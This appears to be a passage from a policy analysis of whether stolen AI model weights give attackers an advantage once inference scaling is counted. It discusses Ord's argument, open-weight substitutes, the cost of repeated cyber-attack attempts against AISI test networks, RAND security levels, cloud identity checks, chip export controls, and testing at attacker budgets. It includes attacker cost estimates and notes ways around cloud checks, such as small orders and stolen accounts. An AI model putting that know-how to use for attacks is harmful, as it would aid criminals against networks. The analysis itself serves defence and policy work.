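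Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that stolen weights could become less valuable if training stayed at roughly the level of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, while developers improved results by using 100 times as much inference on each task. The weights would then save the thief only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which he says was falling about fourfold each year, and "the thief would still have to pay the high inference-at-deployment costs". He says open-weight models would likewise be less useful and less dangerous if every good answer took a vast amount of computing.

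Ord's argument assumes that most extra computing goes into running models rather than training them, and he treats the opposite case separately. His claim that inference would cost the thief much more than training had cost the developer applies to a thief who uses the model on the scale of today's leading services, not to one with a few targets. By the estimate above, 10,000 attempts cost about $220,000, or 0.3% of the $78 million that Nevo cites for GPT-4. Spending the full $78 million on inference would take 3.6 million attempts and occupy 1,000 chips for almost a year.

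Ord also notes that a user could apply 100,000 times the usual inference to a few important tasks, and that someone with a single question could generate trillions of tokens before the cost became noticeable beside that of training. When he wrote, this was of limited use because most methods stopped improving long before reaching such budgets, though he expected that to change. It has changed in cybersecurity, where AISI found that newer models benefit from budgets that did not help older ones.

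Developments since 2025 also count against the assumption that the weights would stop improving. Newer models succeed more often on the same security tasks and use fewer tokens, so a thief now gets more from each token than Ord's scenario allowed. His argument better supports the claim that a thief can't replace a commercial provider, a conclusion Banerjee also reaches about Russia and OpenAI.

### What anyone can already download

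Open-weight models allow unlimited, unmonitored sampling without a theft. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones, and AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks. If extra attempts with an open model could make up for that gap, stealing a closed one would add little.

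Ord's rule of thumb is that ten times the inference is worth about five times the computing used to train a model. He cites Epoch AI's estimate that training computing grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024. On those figures, a user could make up for a four-month lag with about twice the inference, and a seven-month lag with about four times. These estimates are surely too optimistic, because models also improve through better methods and data. Ord warns against relying on the formula. Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview only months apart, but their success rates on Firefox attacks differed about 90-fold.

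Even so, a large difference in success rates may not matter to someone who needs only one success. An attacker who needed a single working Firefox attack could also have got it from Opus 4.6, with a few hundred attempts.

The same is true of The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. A 100-million-token attempt with Kimi K3 costs about $43 on rented chips. At one completion in ten attempts, each completion costs about $430. With a stolen closed model that finishes six times in ten and costs the same to run, it would cost $72. Either sum is small for a criminal group. If Kimi K3's true rate were one in 400, about the lowest rate consistent with its single success, a completion would cost $17,000.

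More attempts can close the gap when the user can reset the target and recognise a success. Against a live network that allows one try, the open model's chance would be 10% and the stolen model's 60%, and more hardware would not change either figure. Both chances would be lower on a network with defenders. More attempts can't help when the older model's chance is practically zero or the verifier is unreliable. A thief can also repeat attempts, so the better model usually stays ahead when both users raise their budgets, as AISI found when it raised the limit to 50 million tokens.

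A stolen model's advantage over a downloaded one is therefore greatest where repetition is least useful. Someone who has to succeed on the first try has more reason to steal a model than someone who wants to make thousands of attempts on copies of a program, because an open model already allows those attempts and will find many of the same flaws.

### Protecting the weights

Better security at AI companies would address theft directly. RAND's study set out five security levels. The highest, SL5, aims to withstand priority operations by the most capable states. More detailed plans followed in 2026. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built facilities in which hardware lets data flow in only one direction across certain boundaries. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first version of requirements for data centres where companies develop models.

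Such protection interferes with ordinary business. RAND lists limited connectivity and fixed software among the constraints of its design, but customers want models that can browse the web and developers want to update them often. The SL5 standard acknowledges this conflict and calls for rules that preserve productivity and that companies can revise. Securing the weights file also doesn't protect the knowledge of how to build a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that this knowledge is spread across code, documents and people, and that some of it could leak in a brief conversation.

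The main objection is that open-weight models will soon offer much of what the thief would have stolen. If they stay four to seven months behind closed models, securing a closed model's weights delays unlimited access to its abilities by about that long. The delay is still valuable if defenders use it, because a few months is enough to patch many serious flaws, though the backlog of unchecked findings limits how many. During those months, attackers also lack the closed model's higher success rate against targets they can try only once.

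### Checks on cloud customers and controls on chips

A thief who rents hardware must go through a cloud company, which could verify customers' identities and report large or suspicious orders. The rental market already makes anonymity difficult for big users. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* notes that contracts of a year or more typically require a 25% prepayment. On a three-year contract for 1,000 B300s, the prepayment would be tens of millions of dollars even at a steep discount from Nebius's price, and few companies would take such an order from a stranger.

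Identity checks work least well on small orders. Eight chips are enough for 84 attempts a day, and an order that size looks like thousands of legitimate ones. Thieves can also use stolen cloud accounts, as in the LLMjacking cases, or rent from someone who has already passed the checks. SemiAnalysis reports that some renters sublet parts of their clusters during the shortage. A cloud company can't tell a stolen model from a legitimately downloaded one without inspecting what its customers run, and many customers would refuse to allow that. Identity checks would help investigators after an attack more than they would reduce the number of attempts, and they wouldn't affect a state with its own data centres.

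Controls on chip sales, such as US restrictions on exports to China since 2022, do affect states. They can keep a country on older hardware, which is a serious handicap for running large models. Quilici and colleagues found that Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, ran Kimi K3 poorly, partly because nobody had tuned the software for them. For the smaller DeepSeek R1, SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost per million tokens at $1.19 on H100s and $0.08 on the newer GB300, though SemiAnalysis warns that its method doesn't count chips the same way for every system.

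A fifteenfold rise in cost would still leave the attacker able to solve most tasks, because the diminishing returns that limited the thief's gain from extra attempts also limit the loss from making fewer. In the mixed collection of tasks, cutting 10,000 attempts to 667 lowers the share solved from 94.3% to 87.2%. To stop repeated attempts at a few targets, chip controls would have to keep a country from obtaining even a few dozen modern chips, and smugglers can move that many. Chip controls are much better suited to limiting uses that need tens of thousands of chips, such as AI research or a commercial service.

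### Testing at a thief's budget

Evaluators could also measure what a model can do with as many attempts as a thief could afford. The criminal group in the table can make 2,500 attempts in a month, while AISI made five or ten at each task. Ten failures in a row are consistent with a success rate as high as 26%, and even at a far lower rate, at least one of 2,500 attempts would almost certainly succeed. A developer that relies on ten attempts to decide how well to guard its weights may be underestimating what a thief could do with the model.

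The objection is that such testing would be expensive. To show with 95% confidence that someone who makes 2,500 attempts has less than a 5% chance of succeeding even once, an evaluator would have to show that the success rate per attempt is below about one in 50,000. That takes nearly 150,000 attempts without a success, about sixty times as many as the attacker makes. At $10 per attempt, the average cost of AISI's attempts, testing a single task would cost about $1.5 million.

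Evaluators can get a rougher answer for much less. On a long task, they can measure how often the model gets past each step, restoring the state between tries, and multiply the rates. For the ten-step task in the mathematics section, a few dozen tries per step would show that a full run succeeds roughly once in a thousand attempts, so a success would fit within the criminal group's monthly budget. Real steps may not be independent, so evaluators would need to check such estimates with full runs on tasks where successes are common enough to count.
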